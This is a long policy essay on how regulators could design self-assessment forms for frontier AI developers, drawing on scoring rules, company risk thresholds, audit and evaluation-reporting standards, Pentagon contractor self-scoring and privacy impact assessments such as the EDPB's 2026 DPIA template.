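A proper scoring rule is a way of marking forecasts under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what they really believe. The best known comes from Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist who published it in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% gets 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

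To see why honesty pays, suppose the true probability is q. The expected score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which reflects how unpredictable the event is. The other term, (p − q)², is smallest when p equals q, so a forecast above or below q makes the expected score worse.

This works well for rain, because a forecaster soon builds up hundreds of results, but it fails for rare disasters. Suppose a developer reports a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe when the truth is 10%, and each year is independent of the others. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 if the yearly risk is 1% and 0.90¹⁰ = 0.349 if it is 10%. Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore 2.6 times as likely under the false figure as under the true one. A regulator who initially thought the two figures equally plausible would then be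 72% confident in the false one.

The Brier score would mislead the regulator too. In each year without a catastrophe, the false forecast scores 0.0001 and an honest forecast of 10% scores 0.01, so after ten such years the dishonest developer looks like a much better forecaster. The honest developer still has the better expected score, but there is more than a one in three chance of ten years without a catastrophe. If the catastrophe happened, the scores would eventually favor the honest developer, but by then they would hardly matter.

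Forecasts of frequent events are much easier to score. Suppose the same developer predicts before launch that 1% of attacks in an outside test next month will succeed, when the true rate is 10%. If the testers make 100 attempts and ten succeed, that result is nearly two million times more likely under the true rate than under the developer's forecast, provided the attacks are not near copies of one another. A form could ask for several forecasts like this, such as the next model's score on a dangerous-capability test or the number of serious incidents the company will report by June. The regulator should choose the questions, since a company could otherwise fill its record with easy ones, and should stop the company from choosing lenient testers.

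A good record on such questions would show that the developer's staff can forecast the behaviour of their own models, though it would not prove that the developer's estimate of catastrophic risk was right. If a company has repeatedly underestimated how many attacks would succeed, people should be less willing to accept its 1% estimate of that risk.

### Thresholds

Developers can also commit to numbers in advance by stating how much risk they will accept. AI safety researchers often cite aviation as a model. Murray and colleagues explain that American regulators require failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can't test for that long, so they calculate the figure from the failure rates of components they can test. The EU's Code of Practice likewise asks its signatories for "clear and measurable thresholds"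 of acceptable risk.

Frontier developers have so far put numbers on only half of this. They define how bad a disaster would have to be, but describe how likely it would have to be in words, as does California's law. The Future of Life Institute collected the definitions for its 2026 index:

| Source | How bad | How likely |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | "foreseeable and material risk" |
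| Anthropic's compliance framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, among other harms | "foreseeable and material" |
| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A capability that could "meaningfully increase" the risk |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" |

As Stelling and colleagues noted, OpenAI also gives minimal detail on how it judges probability and severity. Nobody could use these definitions to work out whether a model with a one in 10,000 chance of causing such a disaster would be acceptable. In *Responsible Scaling* (2024), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy compared Anthropic's earlier policy with yearly risk limits ranging from 0.01% to 0.00000001%, and could conclude only that Anthropic's thresholds were "probably" above the highest limit.

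xAI went furthest in setting numerical limits on test results, with an awkward start. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), an early version of its risk management framework, gave the threshold for a virology test as "X% (e.g. 15%)". The final version, published that August, set real limits. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, another LessWrong post, calls the thresholds "near-meaningless" because meeting them provides little evidence of safety. The Future of Life Institute adds that xAI did not connect them to particular threats or to safeguards that would follow if a model failed.

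xAI later wrote that the MASK results of its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, did not pose serious concerns, because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The limit had no exception for coding models, as the post points out. Whatever the merits of xAI's explanation, readers could compare it with a rule that the company had written down. A promise to keep dishonesty "acceptably low" would have needed no explanation.

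Anthropic had a similar difficulty with a better-designed threshold. It had decided that a score below 0.6 on an internal test of AI research, a figure the test's designer chose by judgement, would rule out a model matching an entry-level researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic reported this, then relied on other evidence, including a survey in which none of 16 technical staff thought the model could be made to replace such a researcher within three months. It rated the risk from automated research "very low". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the case with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that rating. This does not mean that METR found the risk to be high.

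The 0.613 didn't settle the question, but it gave outsiders something definite to argue about. A threshold also gives a company a reason to work on meeting the number instead of reducing the risk. If the company chooses the restricted queries itself, it can get below 1 in 20 by improving its safeguards or by choosing queries that the model already refuses. Mowshowitz also expects that a leading developer whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. A form could make this harder to do quietly by printing last year's threshold beside the box for this year's, and asking for the test result and the decision that followed.

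## What changes when every claim must come with evidence?

A developer can enter a false percentage on a form as easily as a false sentence. Requiring evidence gives outsiders a chance to detect false answers, but "evidence" can mean anything from the title of a report to a new test by people the developer did not choose. For example, many developers claim that "External experts tested the model for biological risk before release." A form could require any of six levels of support for that claim.

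| What the developer must provide | What a reader can conclude | What the reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| A named document | The company says that a report exists, and somebody could ask for it | Whether it has anything to do with the claim |
| An evidence locator (document, version, page or log entry) | Which passage the company is relying on | Whether the passage supports the claim, unless the reader can open it |
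| The document itself | Who the testers were, when they worked and what they concluded, if the document covers this | Whether it summarises the results fairly |
| Raw results (the questions, the model's answers and the scores) | How hard the test was, and whether the scores are right | Whether the company left out other runs, or released a different version |
| Access for a checker | That somebody outside the company has talked to the testers and compared the versions | Whether the company hid anything from the checker |
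| An independent test | How the model performs when the company isn't in charge | Whether external experts tested it before release |

An independent test is usually the strongest evidence there is, but the one in the last row is evidence about the model, and the claim is about something the company did. A model that no outsider had seen before launch could still pass a new test, and a model that six virologists had spent a month on could still fail one. A regulator needs a checker with access to records to find out whether the company's answers are true, and a test to find out whether the model is dangerous.

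The easiest improvement is to ask for an evidence locator, such as a version and page number, instead of just a document's name. Somebody with the test report open can add these in seconds, but somebody who has never seen it must find it or make up a page number. The PLOS ONE authors had to give page numbers too, and nobody looked them up, so an official has to check at least some of the locators. The version matters because the cited page may later change, as with Anthropic's HAIP links.

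Some published claims don't even reach the first level. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that developers' system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms or don't name them, so readers can't ask the evaluators what they did.

Brundage and colleagues also describe four levels of assurance, which differ in how much access an auditor gets. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system, see limited unpublished material, and rely heavily on what the company tells them. METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage was among the first audits of this kind. At the second level, auditors spend months, interview staff in several departments and repeat a sample of the company's own tests. They also check statistically whether the model they were given behaves like the one on sale. Brundage and colleagues think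 audits at these two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. The two higher levels aim to catch deliberate deception too, but were not yet feasible in January 2026. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing.

OpenAI has since given some of these organisations access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilot includes a secure on-site environment and rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

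### From evidence to an argument

Even perfect evidence that external experts tested a model would not show that the model was safe to release. The experts might have found serious problems, or their test might have been too easy to reveal any. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation address this gap with a safety case, which Brundage and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. Britain made offshore oil companies write safety cases after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

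A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give developers a sample answer that fits this pattern in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk. A company might claim that its model can't troubleshoot laboratory work as an expert would, citing a score of 52% on a multiple-choice test. The argument in the sample answer is that science undergraduates score 60%, and picking from listed answers is probably much easier than rescuing a real experiment, so a model that does worse than the undergraduates is unlikely to be an expert. The sample answer also includes a caveat that about 30% of the questions cover techniques that somebody making a weapon probably wouldn't use.

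A critic can accept the 52% and still reject the conclusion, for instance by arguing that the undergraduates were unusually good. If the form has boxes only for the claim and the evidence, the critic has to guess why the company found 52% reassuring. The form could add a third box for the company's reasoning and the result that would have changed its conclusion.

OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases for its own decisions. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings unfamiliar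 behaviour. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI writes these cases and decides whether they are good enough, so they are still self-assessments, though a regulator could ask to see them.

A safety case can also be performative. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the people responsible for it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Anyone who read the document critically could have seen the bad reasoning, but nobody with the power to ground the aircraft read it that way in time.

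### What a test result should come with

Most of the evidence in a frontier developer's form will be test results, and a score alone is poor evidence. Developers usually report scores in a model card, a short document published with the model. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the original model card template does not require developers to link each capability to the test, prompts and scoring method behind it, and has no separate structure for safety tests. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, performance measures and computing needs, but more than 80% had nothing on interpretability.

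STREAM is much more demanding. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, some from frontier AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria. These cover why the test matters, how its designers wrote and graded it, how hard the testers tried to get good answers from the model, how the model and humans scored, and what the company concluded. Each test gets one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

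McCaslin and colleagues tried to make STREAM's criteria hard to satisfy with empty prose. The criteria cover the question-writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. "Our test was developed by leading experts" would meet neither, though it would answer a general question about how the test was developed. The information must also be in the model report itself, so a link to another document gets no credit. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the report gives enough detail for a reader to see what is wrong with it.

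*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were partly met by at least one report, but no single report came close to meeting 16. Gemini's report met at most 5 of 19 relevant criteria for any test, and Anthropic's at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. As with the safety frameworks, companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

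None of the three reports met the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, fully describing how the testers prompted the model, and stating what result would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic, for example, had a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", and readers could not tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan an attack.

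OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its older model o1, and stated that the model had to choose a single correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. OpenAI could not have followed this recommendation before SecureBio published it, but its report did not warn that the easier version might not distinguish the two models. A regulator who saw only the two 59% scores would have missed this improvement and concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

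Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others. They acknowledge that this comparison was partly unfair because Gemini took an easier version of the virology test than the experts did.

Reed and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on STREAM, chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. So other companies' reports would probably have done worse. The researchers had the impression that reports had become more detailed over the years, and frontier developers have published many more since.

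### Defence contractors who scored themselves

Reed and colleagues could check whether the reports contained enough detail, but not whether they were true. The American arms industry provides a better example of checking. Many companies that work for the Pentagon must meet 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, a government standard for protecting sensitive information. Contractors score themselves. They start with 110 points and lose one, three or five for each requirement they haven't met, so the lowest possible score is −203. According to the consultancy ITG, the Pentagon's method assigns these scores a "low level of confidence" because the contractor produces them.

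A Pentagon assessment centre has since checked about 300 of these companies, and Federal News Network reports that only 25% met all 110 requirements. Synack's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push* gives a similar earlier count, with three-quarters of 220 contractors falling short.

This doesn't mean that three-quarters of contractors exaggerated, because a company could honestly report 80 and fail the check. The contract clause published by the Defense Acquisition Regulations System (2022) has a space for the date on which a contractor expects to reach 110. Measuring exaggeration would require comparing each company's own score with the centre's, and the published totals don't include that comparison. Individual gaps can be enormous. Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score* describes a contractor that reported a positive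 score when its assessed score was −142. The US Justice Department, which settled the case in 2025, put the reported score at 104, which is 246 points higher. But cases that end in a settlement with prosecutors are not typical.

It is also unclear whether the 300 companies were typical. The official in charge of the assessments suggested extrapolating the 25% to the whole industry. If his centre mostly chose companies with important contracts, they probably had bigger security teams than the rest, and the industry-wide share would be lower. If it chose companies it already had doubts about, which is consistent with ITG's description of the method, the industry-wide share could be higher.

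The errors lasted partly because nobody checked for them. The DoD Inspector General (2022) found contractors with basic gaps, including one with no plan for responding to a security incident, and blamed contracting officers who had not verified compliance. The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), whose second phase would have required many contractors to be assessed by outside firms from 10 November 2026. The Pentagon suspended that phase in July but kept the self-assessments (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). By late October, a task force had outlined some reforms (Federal News Network, 2026, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*).

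The prospect of an outside check may have made contractors more cautious. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 94% were highly confident in their self-assessed readiness in 2024, 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. Only 1% said in 2026 that they were fully ready for a CMMC assessment. Different companies may have answered each year, so the decline is only suggestive. In a study described by MeriTalk, 63% of contractors that had already faced an outside assessor said they had passed on their first attempt. These contractors were assessed before the deadline, and nearly all had paid for help, so the rest would probably do worse.

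AI developers' self-assessments could easily be less accurate than the contractors'. A contractor can get even a question with a definite answer wrong, such as whether it requires a second login step for remote access. A developer has far more room to be generous to itself when judging whether it has tested a model "adequately" for biological risk. Breaking a question into 110 specific requirements helped the Pentagon's checkers know exactly what to look for, but it did not make the contractors' own scores reliable.

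### Keeping secrets

The best evidence about biological risk is often too dangerous to publish, since it may include the steps that a model got right. Brundage and colleagues and McCaslin and colleagues both recommend redacted public versions, which can show readers roughly what a model can do without showing them how to do it. In a sample test question in STREAM, the name of the pathogen and the genetic change are blacked out, but readers can still see that the model had to give laboratory steps, safety measures and a way of confirming success. The sample answer marks where about 600 words of protocol were removed, and a note places the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty.

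The company decides what to redact, though, and readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a dangerous result or an embarrassing one. STREAM therefore asks developers to show the redacted details to an independent party, such as a national AI safety institute, and to include that party's statement in the report. A statement that only confirms receipt of the confidential annex adds almost nothing, so a form should ask the independent party to state whether the redacted material supports the claim.

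### Sparing small firms

Assembling evidence takes time, which burdens small organisations most. According to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026), the Pentagon halted outside cybersecurity assessments after government research suggested that they would drive many businesses out of defence work. The estimated cost to small businesses was more than $7 billion. This burden is a weak excuse for a frontier developer that spends billions on computing, but the HAIP framework also covers much smaller organisations, including a school.

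Sampling would reduce the work. Every organisation could say where the evidence for each claim is, and officials would then ask only a few organisations for the documents. If a developer makes 200 claims and ten are false, an official who checks 20 at random has about a 66% chance of picking at least one false claim. If only one is false, the chance is 10%, and that one may be the claim that the filters work. Officials should therefore always check the few claims that a release depends on and sample the rest.

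Regulators can also ask for more evidence from companies whose models are more dangerous. Brundage and colleagues recommend their lowest level of audit for frontier AI in general and the second level for the companies closest to the state of the art. But somebody has to identify those companies in advance, and a small developer can catch up within months.

### Evidence chosen to flatter

A company can mislead a reader using only genuine documents. McCaslin and colleagues describe developers that reported results only for models with their safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed those safeguards. Asking for more evidence doesn't solve this if the company still chooses all of it.

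Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set the measures and criteria themselves instead of approving the company's selection. With a self-assessment form, the regulator could wait until the company had submitted its answers and then name the tests whose raw results it wanted, including every run the company had abandoned. But the regulator would need staff who knew what to ask for, and a company that learned which tests they favoured could train its models to do well on them.

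Outside assessors also often depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties and making people wait before they move between auditing and industry jobs. OpenAI has backed two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Such rules would make it harder for a company to look for and hire a friendly assessor, but an assessor with few possible clients will still be reluctant to offend one.

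### Too much to read

When the Pentagon asked contractors how to reform its certification scheme, it received over 1,100 responses running to more than 10,000 pages, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Requiring evidence on AI forms could produce a similar volume. If 30 organisations each attached ten pages to each of the 31 numbered questions on the new HAIP form, the OECD would have 9,300 pages to read. A company might also attach extra pages to make a problem harder to find.

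STREAM puts the important details in a single document, with a three-page template. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for versions that both people and software can read, and for an explanation of any field left empty. Software could then find the missing fields, and officials could spend their time on the explanations. But a short summary gives the company another chance to choose what people see, so each line still needs a locator for the fuller record.

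Evidence also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models, filters and tools. They recommend that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding if an assumption fails. A developer could do the same on a form by noting beside a biological test result that it holds only for the model version and filters tested.

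## What do filed privacy impact assessments show?

Organisations were writing risk assessments of their own technology long before frontier AI existed, most often for privacy. In a privacy impact assessment (PIA), an organisation works out how a new project could harm people's privacy and how it will address those harms, ideally while it can still change the project. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reports that PIAs became steadily more common from the mid-1990s. The law often makes them compulsory and specifies what they must cover, so they are closer to an AI developer's form than a scientist's checklist is. But the most detailed evidence comes from public bodies, which don't have to impress investors or sell a product.

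### What an assessment must contain

In the United States, the E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to complete a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before they build or buy a system that holds information about identifiable people. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) describes the White House budget office's instructions for PIAs. They require an agency to identify the threats to privacy, discuss alternatives, choose measures against the risks and explain its final design. The agency must also state which choices it made as a result of the PIA, so an agency that changed nothing should have to say so.

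The EU's version is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires one when an organisation plans to process personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Rijo (2026), in *DPIA*, lists the four things it must contain:

- a description of the processing and its purposes
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate
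- an assessment of the risks to the people concerned
- the measures planned against those risks

Necessity and proportionality are easy to confuse. Suppose an office wants to replace its door badges with fingerprint readers. The readers are unnecessary if badges keep intruders out just as well. Even if the readers work better, they may be disproportionate, because keeping out one more intruder a year might not justify storing everybody's fingerprints.

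If the risk is still high after the planned measures, the organisation has to consult its regulator before it starts processing the data, and the regulator can take up to 14 weeks to reply. Regulators can fine a company that skips a required DPIA up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR does not prescribe a format, so organisations use very different forms.

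### The 79 DPIAs from EU bodies

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions and agencies, which follow a separate regulation with very similar rules on DPIAs. In 2024 the EDPS asked 72 of them for recent DPIAs, up to ten each from the Commission, the Parliament and the Council's secretariat and two each from the rest. It received 79 of a possible 168, largely because 31 bodies had never done a DPIA or had none of the kind requested. García Sánchez (2024) presented the results in *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* to the bodies' data protection officers, their in-house advisers on privacy law.

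The EDPS asked only for DPIAs where the body had then decided not to consult it, so the sample leaves out the projects that the bodies themselves considered most worrying. According to the EDPS's summary of the final report, the survey covered administrative data and not the police and criminal justice work of agencies such as Europol.

Fifteen of the 79 DPIAs, from nine bodies, lacked the minimum content on necessity and proportionality. Usually, the writer had argued that the processing was necessary but never considered whether it was proportionate.

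A larger group, 37 of the 79, did not adequately assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, which are the main reason for doing a DPIA. Some of these documents assessed the wrong risks. García Sánchez thought the bodies relied too much on information security methods, which deal with leaks, break-ins and lost data. For example, software that screens job applicants can be secure and still reject good candidates because of their age. His slides repeat earlier EDPS guidance that a process working as planned can harm people, and that a body must consider their interests as well as its own legal liability.

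A frontier developer could easily make the same substitution. If a form asked about "risks from the model", the developer could write at length about preventing theft of the model, which it wants to do anyway, and say little about what paying customers can do with it. A form that asked separately about harm from a model working as intended would make this harder.

Many DPIAs gave numerical scores without explaining how the writer reached them. An undefined 3 out of 5 on an AI form has the same problem. The criteria for likelihood and severity were often unclear, and some writers identified a risk and then ignored it in the assessment. One DPIA referred to "possible measures" without naming any. García Sánchez warned against simply copying a service provider's documentation.

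Only three of the 79 DPIAs recorded consultation with representatives of the people affected. Forty-five recorded some input from the data protection officer, and 26 recorded the officer's involvement in deciding whether to consult the EDPS. Other bodies may have consulted these people without recording it, but a reader couldn't tell from the DPIA.

Several bodies told the EDPS that they had never consulted it because their measures had always reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The EDPS had expected few consultations, but more than it received. A body that scores its risks low avoids waiting for the EDPS's reply, so it has a reason to underrate them. Because the scores are unexplained, readers can't tell from them whether any body did this. However, according to Rijo, FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks low and was still fined under the GDPR's article on DPIAs.

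### Good and bad templates

García Sánchez blamed some of the omissions on the forms. He wrote in his slides that good templates don't guarantee good DPIAs, but "bad templates invariably make for bad DPIAs". Before starting a DPIA, a body does a short threshold assessment to decide whether it needs one. Some templates had no place to carry over the results, so a writer could identify a risk in the threshold assessment and then leave it out of the DPIA. Other templates were built around information security and made it difficult to address any other kind of risk.

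Checklists with full written instructions, including examples and counterexamples, produced the best results, while spreadsheets did worse. The checklists did particularly well when the writer had to justify each tick. García Sánchez also quotes a template that made the writer record the data protection officer's concerns and explain what the body had done about them. Writing only "We consulted the officer" would visibly leave half of that question unanswered.

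This fits the theory of satisficing, since people can tick a box without knowing anything about the project but usually have to find something out to give a reason. Counterexamples may help in a different way, by ruling out answers that the writer might have hoped were enough. A good example gives the writer something to copy, as the NeurIPS authors did with their stock sentence. Requiring reasons doesn't guarantee substantive answers, though, as the NeurIPS checklist has shown.

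But these findings come from a supervisor's reading of the documents, not a controlled comparison. The slides describe the conclusions as preliminary and do not give the number of DPIAs in each format or explain how the EDPS judged which format did best. The bodies also chose their own templates. One with an experienced data protection officer would probably pick a better form and fill it in better, so the form may matter less than it seems to. The EDPS also has a stake in the result, because it publishes a template that 39 of the bodies use.

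The finding about omissions is more convincing than the ranking of formats. When a form has no space for a risk, it is easy to see why the risk was left out. It is much harder to tell from finished documents why the answers on one form are better reasoned than those on another.

### A page and a half, or 48 pages

Bamberger and Mulligan compared two US departments that planned to use the same basic technology, radio frequency identification (RFID), under the same law. A scanner can detect an RFID chip from a distance. The State Department wanted to put chips in American passports. The Department of Homeland Security wanted them in foreign visitors' arrival and departure forms, to record when people crossed the land borders.

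The State Department's privacy impact assessment for the passport was a page and a half long. Its seven paragraphs did not discuss how the technology worked, the alternatives, the risks or how to reduce them, which is most of what the budget office's instructions require. After critics attacked the passport's security and privacy, the department adopted it with significant changes.

Homeland Security's PIAs for its programme covered what State's had left out: the design of the system, the reasons for choosing it, the threats to privacy and the measures against them, and a plan for adding protections later. They came to 48 single-spaced pages, though length alone would prove little.

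Both departments were subject to the same law, so it can't explain the difference. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute it mainly to how the departments were organised and who worked there. Protecting privacy is a secondary task for any department and often gets in the way of its main one, so it has to be somebody's job to insist on it. Homeland Security had a chief privacy officer, a post Congress had created by statute. Such an officer needs the expertise to recognise a threat in a technical design, and enough independence to write it down when colleagues want the project to go ahead. Homeland Security also faced outside pressure from a privacy advisory committee, Congress and the public, who all examined the border programme.

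Homeland Security abandoned the chips in 2007. The chips could show that a form had left the country, but not that the person carrying it was the one who had entered with it. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the PIAs and the outside attention contributed greatly to the decision. They may be right, but congressional auditors had also reported the flaw, and early tests had shown that the system was unreliable, so the programme might have failed anyway.

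The two cases show that a legal duty with a list of required contents does not ensure similar documents. They can't show whether expertise, independence or outside scrutiny mattered most, because Homeland Security had all three. The programmes also differed, as one put a chip in citizens' passports while the other linked each visitor's form to a large government database, which gave its assessment more to cover. Bamberger and Mulligan call their paper an "initial exploration".

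Their figures on other PIAs show how misleading a simple count would be, since ranking departments by forms submitted would have put State far ahead of Homeland Security. Homeland Security was among the worst departments for completing PIAs, and 76% of its systems that needed a PIA had none that met the requirements. State reported complete or current PIAs for 151% of its systems, an impossible figure that apparently came from a difference in terminology.

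Better-designed form fields would have made the State Department's omissions obvious, but someone who knew little about RFID could still have filled in each field by copying a sentence from the manufacturer's brochure. This suggests that forms for AI companies should ask who prepared the answers and whether that person could refuse to sign them.

### Too late, and mostly out of sight

Later research supports parts of this explanation. *Dedicated Leadership Can Improve Programs and Address Challenges* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined privacy at 24 large federal agencies. Most of the agencies' senior privacy officials had other main duties, such as managing IT. Twenty-one agencies reported difficulty getting enough resources for privacy, and 17 had trouble hiring privacy staff.

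The agencies and outside experts saw benefits in PIAs, including better public information and risk management. They also described three common obstacles. Staff did not always start the PIA early enough to affect decisions, privacy offices did not know about every system that held personal data, and those offices could not hold colleagues accountable for doing the work. The GAO reviewed agencies' policies and asked officials about their experience but did not grade a sample of PIAs, so its report is better evidence of why PIAs go wrong than of how often they do.

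Frontier AI has the same timing problem, because California's transparency report is due only at release. A company that first looks at the required topics in launch week can describe the tests it has run, but it has little time to run any that are missing and a strong incentive not to find a problem. A regulator could easily send companies the questions before training ends.

The wider research on PIAs is thin. Iwaya and colleagues began with 746 search results and found 45 studies of how organisations use PIAs in practice. Only four were quantitative, and the 28 qualitative ones had weaknesses in their methods. Their findings conflict on whether PIAs are widespread or whether most practitioners have never used one. This literature can suggest what goes wrong with a form, but it can't show how much a better one would help.

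*Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare survey of how people write DPIAs, conducted in March 2025. It analyses 29 responses from people who had worked on DPIAs, mostly in large organisations. Ninety per cent used text templates, and 55% named a tool that their own organisation had developed. Only two respondents used specialised software, and one used AI. Nearly half worked in teams of two to four people.

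Representatives of the people affected took part in 17% of the teams, a higher share than three in 79, but this amounts to only five respondents. Hansen and colleagues recruited people by email and on social media, so they probably heard from those who take DPIAs unusually seriously. They also cite a warning from Georgiadis and Poels that offering a long list of ready-made privacy controls might do more harm than good. An AI form with 17 safeguards to tick could have the same effect if companies picked whatever sounded suitable.

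Hardly anyone outside an organisation sees its DPIAs. Only eight of the EU bodies had a policy of publishing theirs, and Hansen and colleagues found published reports hard to find. Wadhwa (2012) had called for a central repository more than a decade earlier in *Privacy impact assessment reports*. The OECD does publish the reports made under the HAIP framework, so outsiders can compare them. But publication also gives companies more reason to polish their answers, so they may write more performative assessments and fewer half-finished ones than the EU bodies.

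### The 2026 EU template

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, has drafted a common form. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) was open for comment until 9 June. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA* reports that the board then began reviewing the comments before adopting a final version. According to the EDPB (2026), national regulators plan to adopt the form after the consultation, either as their only template or as a "meta-template" that their own must be compatible with.

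The draft deals with most of the omissions that García Sánchez found, though a careless or reluctant writer could still leave gaps:

| Problem in the 79 DPIAs | What the draft requires | What a writer could still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment of proportionality | Separate boxes for necessity and proportionality, each with evidence | The strongest argument against the project |
| Only security risks | One table for harm when everything works as designed, another for failures and attacks | Any right the writer did not think of, since both tables leave the writer to name the rights at risk |
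| Unexplained scores | The meaning of each level, and a discussion of whether each risk is acceptable | Why a particular risk scored 2 and not 3 |
| Risks lost after the threshold assessment | Tick boxes for the reasons for doing a DPIA | How those reasons relate to the risks assessed later |
| No record of the data protection officer's advice | The advice, and how the organisation acted on it | Advice that the officer gave only in conversation |
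| No consultation of the people affected | Their views, or why the organisation did not seek them | A convincing reason |

The separate tables for harm by design and harm by accident are the best idea in the draft. Someone who knows only about cybersecurity can complete the second table but will have trouble with the first. A form for AI developers could copy this by asking first about a model that does exactly what its users want, and then about one that malfunctions or is obtained by people who should not have it.

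The draft also requires the writer to label each protective measure as planned, partially implemented or implemented. This would have helped readers of the first HAIP reports, who often couldn't tell which applied. The separate instructions, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), define "implemented" as operating in practice, with evidence that the measure works as intended. But the form has no column for that evidence, so a writer who never opened the instructions could tick "implemented" for a policy that exists only on paper. An evidence locator beside the box would fix this.

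A more general weakness is that the instructions are in a separate document. García Sánchez favoured checklists that came with full instructions, examples and counterexamples. The board's explainer covers each field and gives some examples, such as typical causes of a data breach, but it has few worked answers and no counterexamples. It tells writers what a threat is but doesn't show them what an inadequate description of one looks like.

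Most tick boxes in the draft have a space for explanation beside them, as the EDPS findings would recommend. The odd exception is the final decision, where the writer ticks whether the organisation will abandon the project, consult the regulator, go ahead, or go ahead on certain conditions, and can "optionally" justify the choice. The earlier answers should contain the reasons, but a regulator would have to piece them together. A sentence naming the risk that came closest to stopping the project would be short and hard to copy from another DPIA.

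The European Banking Federation, or EBF (2026), complained that the draft has elements of a "tick-the-box approach" and wanted the board to state explicitly that nobody has to use it. IAB Europe (2026), which represents online advertisers, objected to the explainer's claim that the form records a minimum that organisations should always document, because the GDPR doesn't require that much. Both groups represent companies that would have to do the extra work, but IAB Europe has a point. A regulator that presents a recommended form as a minimum can make it compulsory in practice without changing the law. DOT Europe (2026), a technology industry group, welcomed the idea of a common template.

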